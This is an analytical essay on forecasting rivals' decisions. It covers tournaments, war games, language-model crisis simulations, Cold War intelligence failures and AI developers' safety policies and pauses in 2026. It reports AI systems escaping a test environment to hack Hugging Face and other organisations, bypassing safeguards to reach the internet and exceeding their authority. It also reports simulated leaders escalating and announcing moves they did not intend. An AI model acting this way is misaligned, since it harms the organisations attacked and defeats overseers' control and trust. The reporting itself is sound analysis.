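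Bueno de Mesquita's forecasting model has been difficult to replicate because he sold forecasts commercially and did not release the full code. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), had to reconstruct the model from his published descriptions.

The model suits decisions that a group negotiates along a single scale, such as the length of a pause or the strictness of an export rule. It is much less suitable for a secret choice by one leader, and a decision to corrupt a rival's training runs isn't a point on a scale that people can negotiate over.

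### Tetlock's experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events over nearly two decades, usually by assigning probabilities to three possible outcomes. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better than those who relied on one big theory. Accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

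Later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which teams of researchers collected volunteers' probability forecasts on hundreds of geopolitical questions, typically whether a named event, such as a missile test or a leader's departure, would happen by a given date. IARPA used the Brier score to measure accuracy, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won clearly.

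About an hour of training in probability improved the project's forecasts by roughly 10%, and working in teams improved them further. Each year the project put the top 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, on their own teams. They remained unusually accurate in later years, so their success was not just luck.

The project also combined forecasts mathematically. If many people say 70% for partly different reasons, the evidence they hold between them justifies a more confident forecast. One formula for this replaces the average *p* with

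*p*² ÷ [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²],

which turns 70% into about 84%. The right amount of adjustment depends on how much information the forecasters share. If they have all read the same newspaper article, no adjustment is justified.

Tournament methods suit forecasts about public events with a deadline, such as whether a developer will release a named model by a certain date. They help less with reckless moves that stay secret, or with forecasts conditional on a pause that never happens, because nobody can score either. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so its results are weak evidence that anyone can forecast a decision several years away.

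### War games about an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies as they try to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. An outside specialist questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

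Players in the role of technology companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority inside their own companies. American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc was losing, it often used military action to stop the other from deploying its system.

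Agreements to slow down were possible but difficult. They usually required governments to nationalise companies or partner with them, and deception was common even after teams signed. Governments tended to react late, and American elections could disrupt long-term policy. Good outcomes nearly always depended on cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

Some of this closely resembles the theory, especially the losing side's resort to force. But a forecaster can't get a probability from it, because the paper summarises the facilitators' memories and doesn't count how many games ended in war or agreement. Even an exact count, say military action in 20 of 43 games, would only estimate how often players of this game attack one another.

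The designers built the game around a race, so players raced partly because of the rules. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gave them a reason to include plenty of danger. The rules set how fast AI progresses and what each action achieves, which are among the things a forecaster most needs to know. Players face no real consequences, and few have held the jobs they act out. The facilitators noticed that even American participants struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

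Green's role-plays also used amateurs, which shows that inexperience needn't ruin a forecast. However, each role-play began with a detailed account of one actual dispute, offered a short list of decisions, and had a real outcome to compare with the result. *Intelligence Rising* covers years of invented events, and no AI race has ended, so there is no such outcome to compare it with. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenario methods as a way to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Used this way, a game can reveal moves that analysts hadn't considered. The analysts can then turn those moves into precise questions for trained forecasters.

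A narrower game could produce better evidence about the next move in a real dispute. Its designers could describe one developer's release decision, assign players to be the developer's executives and rivals, and run the same situation 20 times. Testing the game's accuracy would require repeating this for many decisions and comparing the results with what the companies did.

### Language models as stand-ins for leaders

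Language models can play hundreds of crisis games cheaply, so researchers have tried using them in place of people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios, one neutral, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

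All five models escalated to some degree, with sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They often built up their forces in response to one another, even in the neutral scenario, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to make it helpful and safe, which suggests that a developer's training choices can matter as much as the crisis. These models are several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

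Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

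At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent. The models answered threats by escalating more often than by complying, and they sometimes announced moves they did not intend to make. They escalated even though they reasoned at length about what the other side believed.

No real leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite several severe crises between nuclear powers. The comparison is imperfect, since Payne designed his scenarios to put the players under heavy pressure and real crises usually end well before that point. But using the simulation's 95% as the chance that a serious nuclear crisis would lead to nuclear use would contradict the historical record.

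*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating such teams in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their overall patterns of choices were similar, but the models differed from the experts on many individual actions and could be more aggressive. The differences depended on the model and on whether it chose actions directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. In those discussions, the simulated players agreed with one another to an unrealistic degree.

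Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. But in the race game, the description of the executive strongly affected several models' play. A forecaster therefore can't assume that telling a model to act like a particular leader will make it behave as that leader would, or even have a consistent effect.

None of these three studies compared the models' choices with what leaders did in an actual crisis. Researchers could test the models' accuracy by giving them the disguised conflicts that Green gave to students and game theorists. But his descriptions have been online for years, so the models' training data may include both the descriptions and the outcomes. A fair test would need disputes that ended after the models' training cutoff or are still unresolved.

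## Why did past estimates of dangerous rivals go wrong?

Intelligence services were forecasting the moves of dangerous rivals long before researchers began testing forecasting methods. Historians have since seen the rival's records or heard from its defectors in some of the best-known cases where these services were wrong, so they can compare the estimate with the truth and look for the mistake in the reasoning. These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they can't show how often such estimates fail. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, claimed in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that hundreds of other estimates had been right.

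### The German atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people believed Germany might be up to two years ahead. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready.

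The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Restricted Data, that Compton had no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that the Germans were as capable as his own colleagues and would make the same choice. The Germans did understand the possibilities equally well, but in 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, they decided that the immense effort needed to build a bomb was beyond their means and kept to a modest programme of reactor research. Compton also wanted more resources for the American project, so he had little reason to question his own warning.

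The Germans made the opposite mistake for a similar reason. Each side expected the other to share its view of whether a bomb was worth attempting. The Germans had judged a bomb too difficult, so they thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces a conversation among captured German physicists after they heard about Hiroshima, in which Werner Heisenberg suggested that the news was a bluff by "some dilettante in America."

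The Americans were slow to change their minds as better evidence came in. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had found no sign of an industrial effort and concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while reports persisted that Germany had enough raw material. A mission called Alsos followed Allied troops into Europe to investigate German science. That November, it found what HistoryNet calls a "large trove of interesting papers" in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring, when Alsos had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists.

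Groves's caution is easier to defend as a decision than as a forecast, because even a 5% chance that Hitler would get an atomic bomb could justify a huge programme. But an official who treats an unacceptable risk as a likely one will be slow to notice when the risk shrinks. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing it in the past tense, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany was not competing.

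### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile that could reach another continent. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the official American forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had.

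| Middle of | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The main forecast of Soviet missile numbers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts saw that the Soviets were still testing their first missile, the SS-6, and assumed they would deploy it widely. The analysts based their numbers on what one or two factories could produce. But Soviet leaders had decided to build very few SS-6s and wait for a smaller successor, because the SS-6 was huge, needed a lot of support equipment and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long.

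The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of the missiles, and a CIA paper treated this as fact that June.

Some evidence pointed against a rapid Soviet missile build-up. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. CIA officials also calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no sign of construction on that scale. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, and nobody could disprove this while spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

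The military services also had budgets to protect. In August 1960, the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the CIA director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the most exaggerated figures came from the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. Self-interest can't explain the whole error, though, because even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true number.

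Satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, settled the question of the missile gap. Penkovsky told the CIA and British intelligence in 1961 that the gap was a hoax, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) cut the American intelligence estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. Analysts had become much better at forecasting within two years because they knew which missile the Soviets were building sites for and roughly how long a site took to complete.

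By then the United States was ahead in long-range missiles, and probably had been since 1959. It had also started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes after the Soviet launches of 1957. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, since Sputnik had already alarmed the public. This is fair but incomplete, because a government most needs accurate analysis when the public is alarmed.

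### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms deliveries to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), completed on 19 September, concluded that they were mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. It acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but judged that installing them would be incompatible with past Soviet practice and would mean taking far greater risks than before. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

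Kent defended the estimate partly by pointing to the evidence available at the time. Observers in Cuba had sent more than a thousand reports in six months. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could relate to offensive weapons, and Kent thought that at most three of them should have given analysts pause. None had arrived by 19 September. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible report to 21 September. The Soviets had also worked hard to hide the operation, naming it after a town in Siberia and sending some units to the Caribbean with winter clothing (Heitchue, 2022).

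Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the Soviets' cautious behaviour in earlier crises. They also assumed that Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro's revolution. In Kent's words, "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." Kent saw Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles as partial vindication, because the analysts had judged the American reaction correctly and Khrushchev had not.

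But the analysts were supposed to predict what Khrushchev would do, including his mistakes. In *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), Smith describes the Soviet leader they imagined as a Russian-speaking Western rational actor who understood American opinion. The real Khrushchev feared a US invasion of Cuba and expected the missiles to prevent it once they were working. The estimate had therefore identified his main aim correctly but misjudged how he thought he could achieve it.

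A difference in beliefs can be enough to reverse a forecast. Suppose Khrushchev valued success at 50 and a forceful American response at −100. If he thought the chance of such a response was 20%, he would value the gamble at 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. An analyst who used the same payoffs but put the chance at 70% would value it at −55 and predict that he would hold back. That prediction could be wrong even if the analyst was right about how the Americans would respond.

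Kent suggested that an "aberrant faction" of the Soviet leadership had briefly got its way. That explanation is strained, because Khrushchev proposed the plan himself and his colleagues approved it. More usefully, Kent suspected that Soviet leaders trusted stolen secrets more than their ambassador's reports, and so understood American opinion poorly. Forecasters predicting a rival's actions therefore need to know who informs its leaders.

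The CIA's director, John McCone, had believed since August 1962 that the Soviets would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that they probably wouldn't install advanced anti-aircraft missiles there unless they had something important to hide from spy planes. He was right, but one correct guess doesn't show that his reasoning would work in other cases.

Kent also argued that analysts should not simply list the worst things a rival could do, because their readers would either stop paying attention or panic. That is a good objection to worst-case forecasts, but it doesn't apply to probabilities. If analysts had given President Kennedy a 15% chance of missiles in Cuba, he would have known that missiles were unlikely but worth looking for. Smith notes that American policymakers now expect analysts to include unlikely outcomes that would matter a great deal.

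### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts that the imaginary war began in Yemen and spread until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Some Soviet officials feared that NATO would use its autumn exercises as cover for a real attack, though NATO had no such plan.

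In 1981, Soviet intelligence began looking for signs of a surprise attack under Project RYaN. Its officers abroad watched for lights on late in government offices and for unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said his colleagues reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them, although they did not believe an attack was coming.

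Signs such as office lights burning late are weak evidence of a coming attack, because they are common in peacetime. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1%, and the lights burn late in 90% of the weeks before an attack and 45% of other weeks. Seeing the lights raises the chance to only about 2%. If Moscow receives reports only about the alarming weeks, the danger will look much greater.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The CIA played down the danger in a 1984 review, but in a secret 1990 report the American president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, 2015). The National Security Archive (2018) later published documents showing that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees."

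Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched Able Archer calmly. The exercise was not entirely routine, although others who doubt the scare have called it that. The National Security Archive (2013) identified at least four elements that earlier exercises had lacked.

The two sides of this dispute are partly arguing about different claims. There is fairly strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared war in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that they thought Able Archer itself was the start of one or that they came close to striking first. Even decades later, it is hard to say whether the CIA's review missed a serious danger or the advisers of 1990 exaggerated one. According to the National Security Archive, President Reagan concluded that "maybe they are scared of us" and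 wanted to meet Soviet leaders to find out.

### The secret biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines, secretly worked for the military. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

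Western governments had accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had given up its own in 1969 after a review came to that conclusion. But Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering could make the weapons far more effective, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said he had believed this until he toured American sites in 1991.

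In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the government consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Meselson then led a team that showed most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

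Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites could not settle the question as they had with the missile gap, because a biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from above. Talking to Soviet diplomats would not have helped much either, because many apparently knew little about the programme and could sincerely defend their country's record.

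The United States greatly underestimated one Soviet breach of the treaty, but it was too suspicious about another alleged breach. In 1981 it accused the Soviets of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain," for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists later found that samples of the supposed weapon closely matched bee droppings.

### A correct warning about Ukraine

American intelligence agencies began warning allies in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. In early December, American officials told reporters that the plan could involve up to 175,000 troops. Russia denied that it intended to attack, but it invaded on 24 February 2022.

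French intelligence had seen the same build-up but doubted that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that his analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and thought that Russia had other options. This was much the same mistake as Kent's analysts had made. The French were right about the cost, but President Vladimir Putin evidently expected a much easier war.

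The Americans did better mainly because they had evidence of Russia's plans as well as its forces. They also took seriously Putin's public claim that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggested that he valued control of Ukraine more than an outsider might expect. And they kept checking whether the preparations were consistent with a bluff. In January 2022, officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. Blood spoils within weeks, so there is little point in sending it there for a show of force that could last months. Blood had also been on the KGB's list of warning signs in 1983, but in 2022 the Americans could also see an invasion force and had intelligence about how Russia meant to use that force.

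Although the warning of an invasion was correct, American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, partly because they had counted Russian weapons without knowing how badly the army would use them. Like Putin, they underestimated Ukraine's will to fight. These mistakes did not make the forecast of an invasion less accurate, and may have made it more convincing, because analysts who expected a quick Russian victory could more easily see why Putin would attack.

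### Where the estimates failed

The next table sorts the mistakes by cause. Some cases appear more than once because several things went wrong.

| Cause | Rival seemed more dangerous than it was | Rival seemed less dangerous than it was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payoffs attributed to the rival | Soviet fears of a NATO first strike | Western belief that biological weapons were of little use to Soviet leaders |
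| Capability taken for intention | German bomb; missile gap | No case here |
| Deception | Khrushchev's boasts about missiles | Cuba; biological weapons |
| Hidden divisions inside the rival | No case here | Soviet diplomats who did not know about the biological weapons programme |
| Misjudged tolerance for risk | No case here | Cuba; French forecast about Ukraine |

Past estimates erred in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct for the mistakes by always raising or always lowering the estimate of danger. The direction seems to depend on how the forecaster reasoned. Those who started from what a rival could build tended to overestimate the danger, which fits Yarhi-Milo's finding that intelligence services judged intentions by the weapons they could count. Forecasters who asked what a sensible leader would do tended to underestimate it, because they left out leaders who were badly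 informed or more willing to gamble. This pattern is tentative because there are so few cases.

The causes also require different remedies. When analysts are inferring a rival's intentions from its capability, they can look for activity that only a real programme would need, as the CIA did when it looked for construction workers. When they are unsure how willing a leader is to take risks, they need evidence of what the leader believes will happen, and more photographs won't help much. They should also estimate the probability that the leader's beliefs are wrong. Where deception is possible, they should discount claims a rival would make whether or not they were true, such as Khrushchev's boast about mass production.

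### Fearful rivals and ambitious ones

A state that correctly estimates what a rival is building must still decide how to respond. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two common views of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each takes the other's defensive weapons as a sign of aggression and builds more, which leaves both less safe. Supporters of this model often cite the outbreak of the First World War. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so a concession encourages it to demand more. The usual example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

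Firmness therefore provokes a fearful rival and restrains an ambitious one. The table gives invented chances that each kind of rival will escalate.

| | If the other side is firm | If the other side offers reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Fearful rival** | 60% | 20% |
| **Ambitious rival** | 20% | 70% |

With these numbers, reassurance is safer than firmness only if the rival is more than 56% likely to be fearful. If that likelihood is 50%, firmness has a 40% chance of leading to escalation and reassurance has a 45% chance. A government can't tell from an arms build-up which kind of rival it faces, since both kinds build arms. American officials who disagree about what China wants from AI are partly disagreeing about which of the two models applies.

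Jervis was especially interested in how a government can remain wrong about a rival. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival is fearful, tries firmness, and sees the rival escalate. According to the table, a fearful rival is three times as likely as an ambitious one to react that way, so the official should raise the estimate to 75%. But governments with peaceful intentions often assume that the rival knows it has nothing to fear. An official who assumes this may take the escalation as proof of ambition and recommend even more firmness. People who overrate the value of reassurance can make the opposite mistake, treating each new demand from an ambitious rival as a sign that they haven't done enough to calm it.

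Rivals can also be both fearful and ambitious. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to protect it from invasion, but he also valued their ability to reach American cities. The settlement of the crisis combined a promise not to invade, which addressed his fear, with a threat of force that made his ambition too dangerous to pursue.

### How a forecast can make itself true

In a spiral, acting on a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a government is deciding whether to race a rival to develop a dangerous technology. The table shows the government's losses, so lower numbers are better.

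| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0 | 100 |
| **Government races** | 20 | 60 |

Analysts report a 40% chance that the rival will race. If that chance is the same whatever the government does, the expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 from holding back and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 from racing, so the government should race.

Now suppose the rival is fearful, and seeing the government race would raise the rival's chance of racing to 80%. The expected loss from racing is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 52, while the expected loss from holding back is still 40. The government should hold back, even though the analysts' estimate of 40% was correct if it did so.

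Racing has a lower expected loss for the government only if the rival would then be less than 50% likely to race. Racing could therefore be the wrong choice even if it raised that likelihood by just 11 percentage points, from 40% to 51%. An analyst who can't estimate the rival's reaction to within about ten points may not be able to say which choice is better.

A government that ignores this effect may never discover its mistake. It races because of the 40% forecast, and four times out of five the rival races too. Officials conclude that the analysts underestimated the danger, and they raise their estimate to 80%. If they again treat the figure as fixed, the expected loss appears to be 80 from holding back and only 52 from racing, so the case for racing looks stronger. If they had held back, the rival would have done the same 60% of the time, but they have no experience of that choice.

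With an ambitious rival, the same calculation can favour racing much more strongly. If the government's racing would lower the chance of the rival racing from 40% to 20%, the expected loss from racing is 28 instead of 36. Acting on the forecast then helps make it false. If the rival holds back because the government raced, critics may later say that the threat never existed.

A public warning can also make a correct estimate look wrong by preventing the move it predicts. The United States published its intelligence about Ukraine partly to make an invasion harder to justify and perhaps to prevent it. If Putin had called off the attack in response, many people would have remembered the warning as a false alarm.

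## How did predictions about AI companies compare with what they did?

Like governments, AI companies act on forecasts about their rivals. If each developer weakens its safeguards because it expects the others to, all their forecasts will seem correct. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and early 2026 followed this pattern fairly closely. But from the summer of 2026, both companies also halted or delayed parts of their work, which few people had predicted.

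### What people expected

Most of the predictions were that competition would weaken safety promises, that no frontier developer would stop on its own, or that rivals would overtake any developer that did. The expectation that competition would weaken safety goes back at least to a 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions.

In June 2026, Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself* raised the question of whether one developer would stop alone. The post discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic wanted a way to slow development, but argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in more than one country to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quoted this condition in an article arguing that the race could not slow down. Noah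 Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

A few more hopeful people argued that if Anthropic stopped for three months and let outsiders verify it, OpenAI and Google would come under enormous pressure to follow. Sceptics replied that a company can make such a move only once, and that the move would be wasted unless researchers elsewhere were already worried enough to join in.

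In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (15 September 2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Anthropic and OpenAI saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. (This sounds more like a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma a company would race even with that assurance.) Martin also expected investors to discourage restraint. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week after the two companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

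None of these predictions came with a probability or a deadline, so nobody can give them a Brier score. They were also vague about what counts as stopping. Someone who said that no developer would stop alone might have meant by "stop" going a year without new models, and a two-week halt to one kind of training would then be little evidence against the prediction.

### Promises that gave way

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with a new model. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, a claim outsiders could not easily check.

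The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A new clause allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce the change.

The reasoning behind the clause resembles Polborn's model, in which all developers become as lax as the least careful one. Companies rarely name a rival's conduct as a reason to lower their own standards. The clause may also be the kind of threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Because OpenAI has to announce each use of the clause, forecasters can check whether the company carries out the threat.

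Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on, which is the same belief that underlies Tan's "saviour premium".

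These changes are good evidence that competition erodes promises, since both companies explicitly tied their standards to what rivals were doing. They are weaker evidence that competition reduced the safety work itself. While Anthropic was dropping its pledge, it was also holding back Mythos, its most capable model, which a forecaster who read only the policy would not have expected. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), an essay otherwise very critical of the company, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

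### The pauses of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The AI had escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking skills. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September.

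The pauses that followed differed greatly in what they stopped. In the table, pretraining means the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and reinforcement learning means later training that rewards the model for success.

| Date (2026) | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Fears that it would help hackers |
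| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Its own hacking incidents |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it exceeded its authority |
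| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In late August, Anthropic also said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for developers to coordinate their speed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary pauses were a good first step, but he wanted industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of decisions each company made as it went along.

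On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of development, and that governments seek an international agreement. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI said they agreed with him, but their statements did not bind their companies to do anything.

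OpenAI has since acknowledged that its pause later that month hurt its competitive position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI acted after an internal model had bypassed security measures to gain unauthorised access to the internet. The pause began less than two weeks after Martin described two companies that would not slow down without assurances. OpenAI had also paused in August, before he wrote, so his description was already a poor fit for short pauses.

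Neither halt kept OpenAI from the front for long. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and by 18 November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked above every Google model on a widely used index of AI capability. This could mean that the company fixed the fault quickly or that it hurried to return to the market, depending on what it changed in those seven weeks.

### How large was Anthropic's delay?

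Amodei announced the pretraining delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He still considered a complete pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had raised the security and alignment standards it required before training its next model (alignment means making a model behave as people intend), and it would move the start from November to January. If Anthropic was not satisfied by then, it would wait longer.

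Anthropic says it is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026). It says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its model weights harder to steal. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company says it will wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones.

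Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its nearest rival kept going at the same speed, the delay would use up almost half the lead. This is more restraint than Anthropic seemed to promise in its February policy, because a lead of a few months is hardly secure.

The actual loss to Anthropic is probably smaller. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note that the company is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept releasing products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay and two more models on 9 November.

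Anthropic was also speeding up when the delay came. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks in every 26 would still progress about one and a half times as fast as the year before.

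Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The complaint is fair, but the essay also contains the best reason to believe the announcement. On 26 October, the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures might let competitors gain ground. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the disclosure is a modest case of tying hands. METR's visit also shows that Anthropic could let outsiders confirm the date if it wanted to.

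### Did rivals exploit the pauses?

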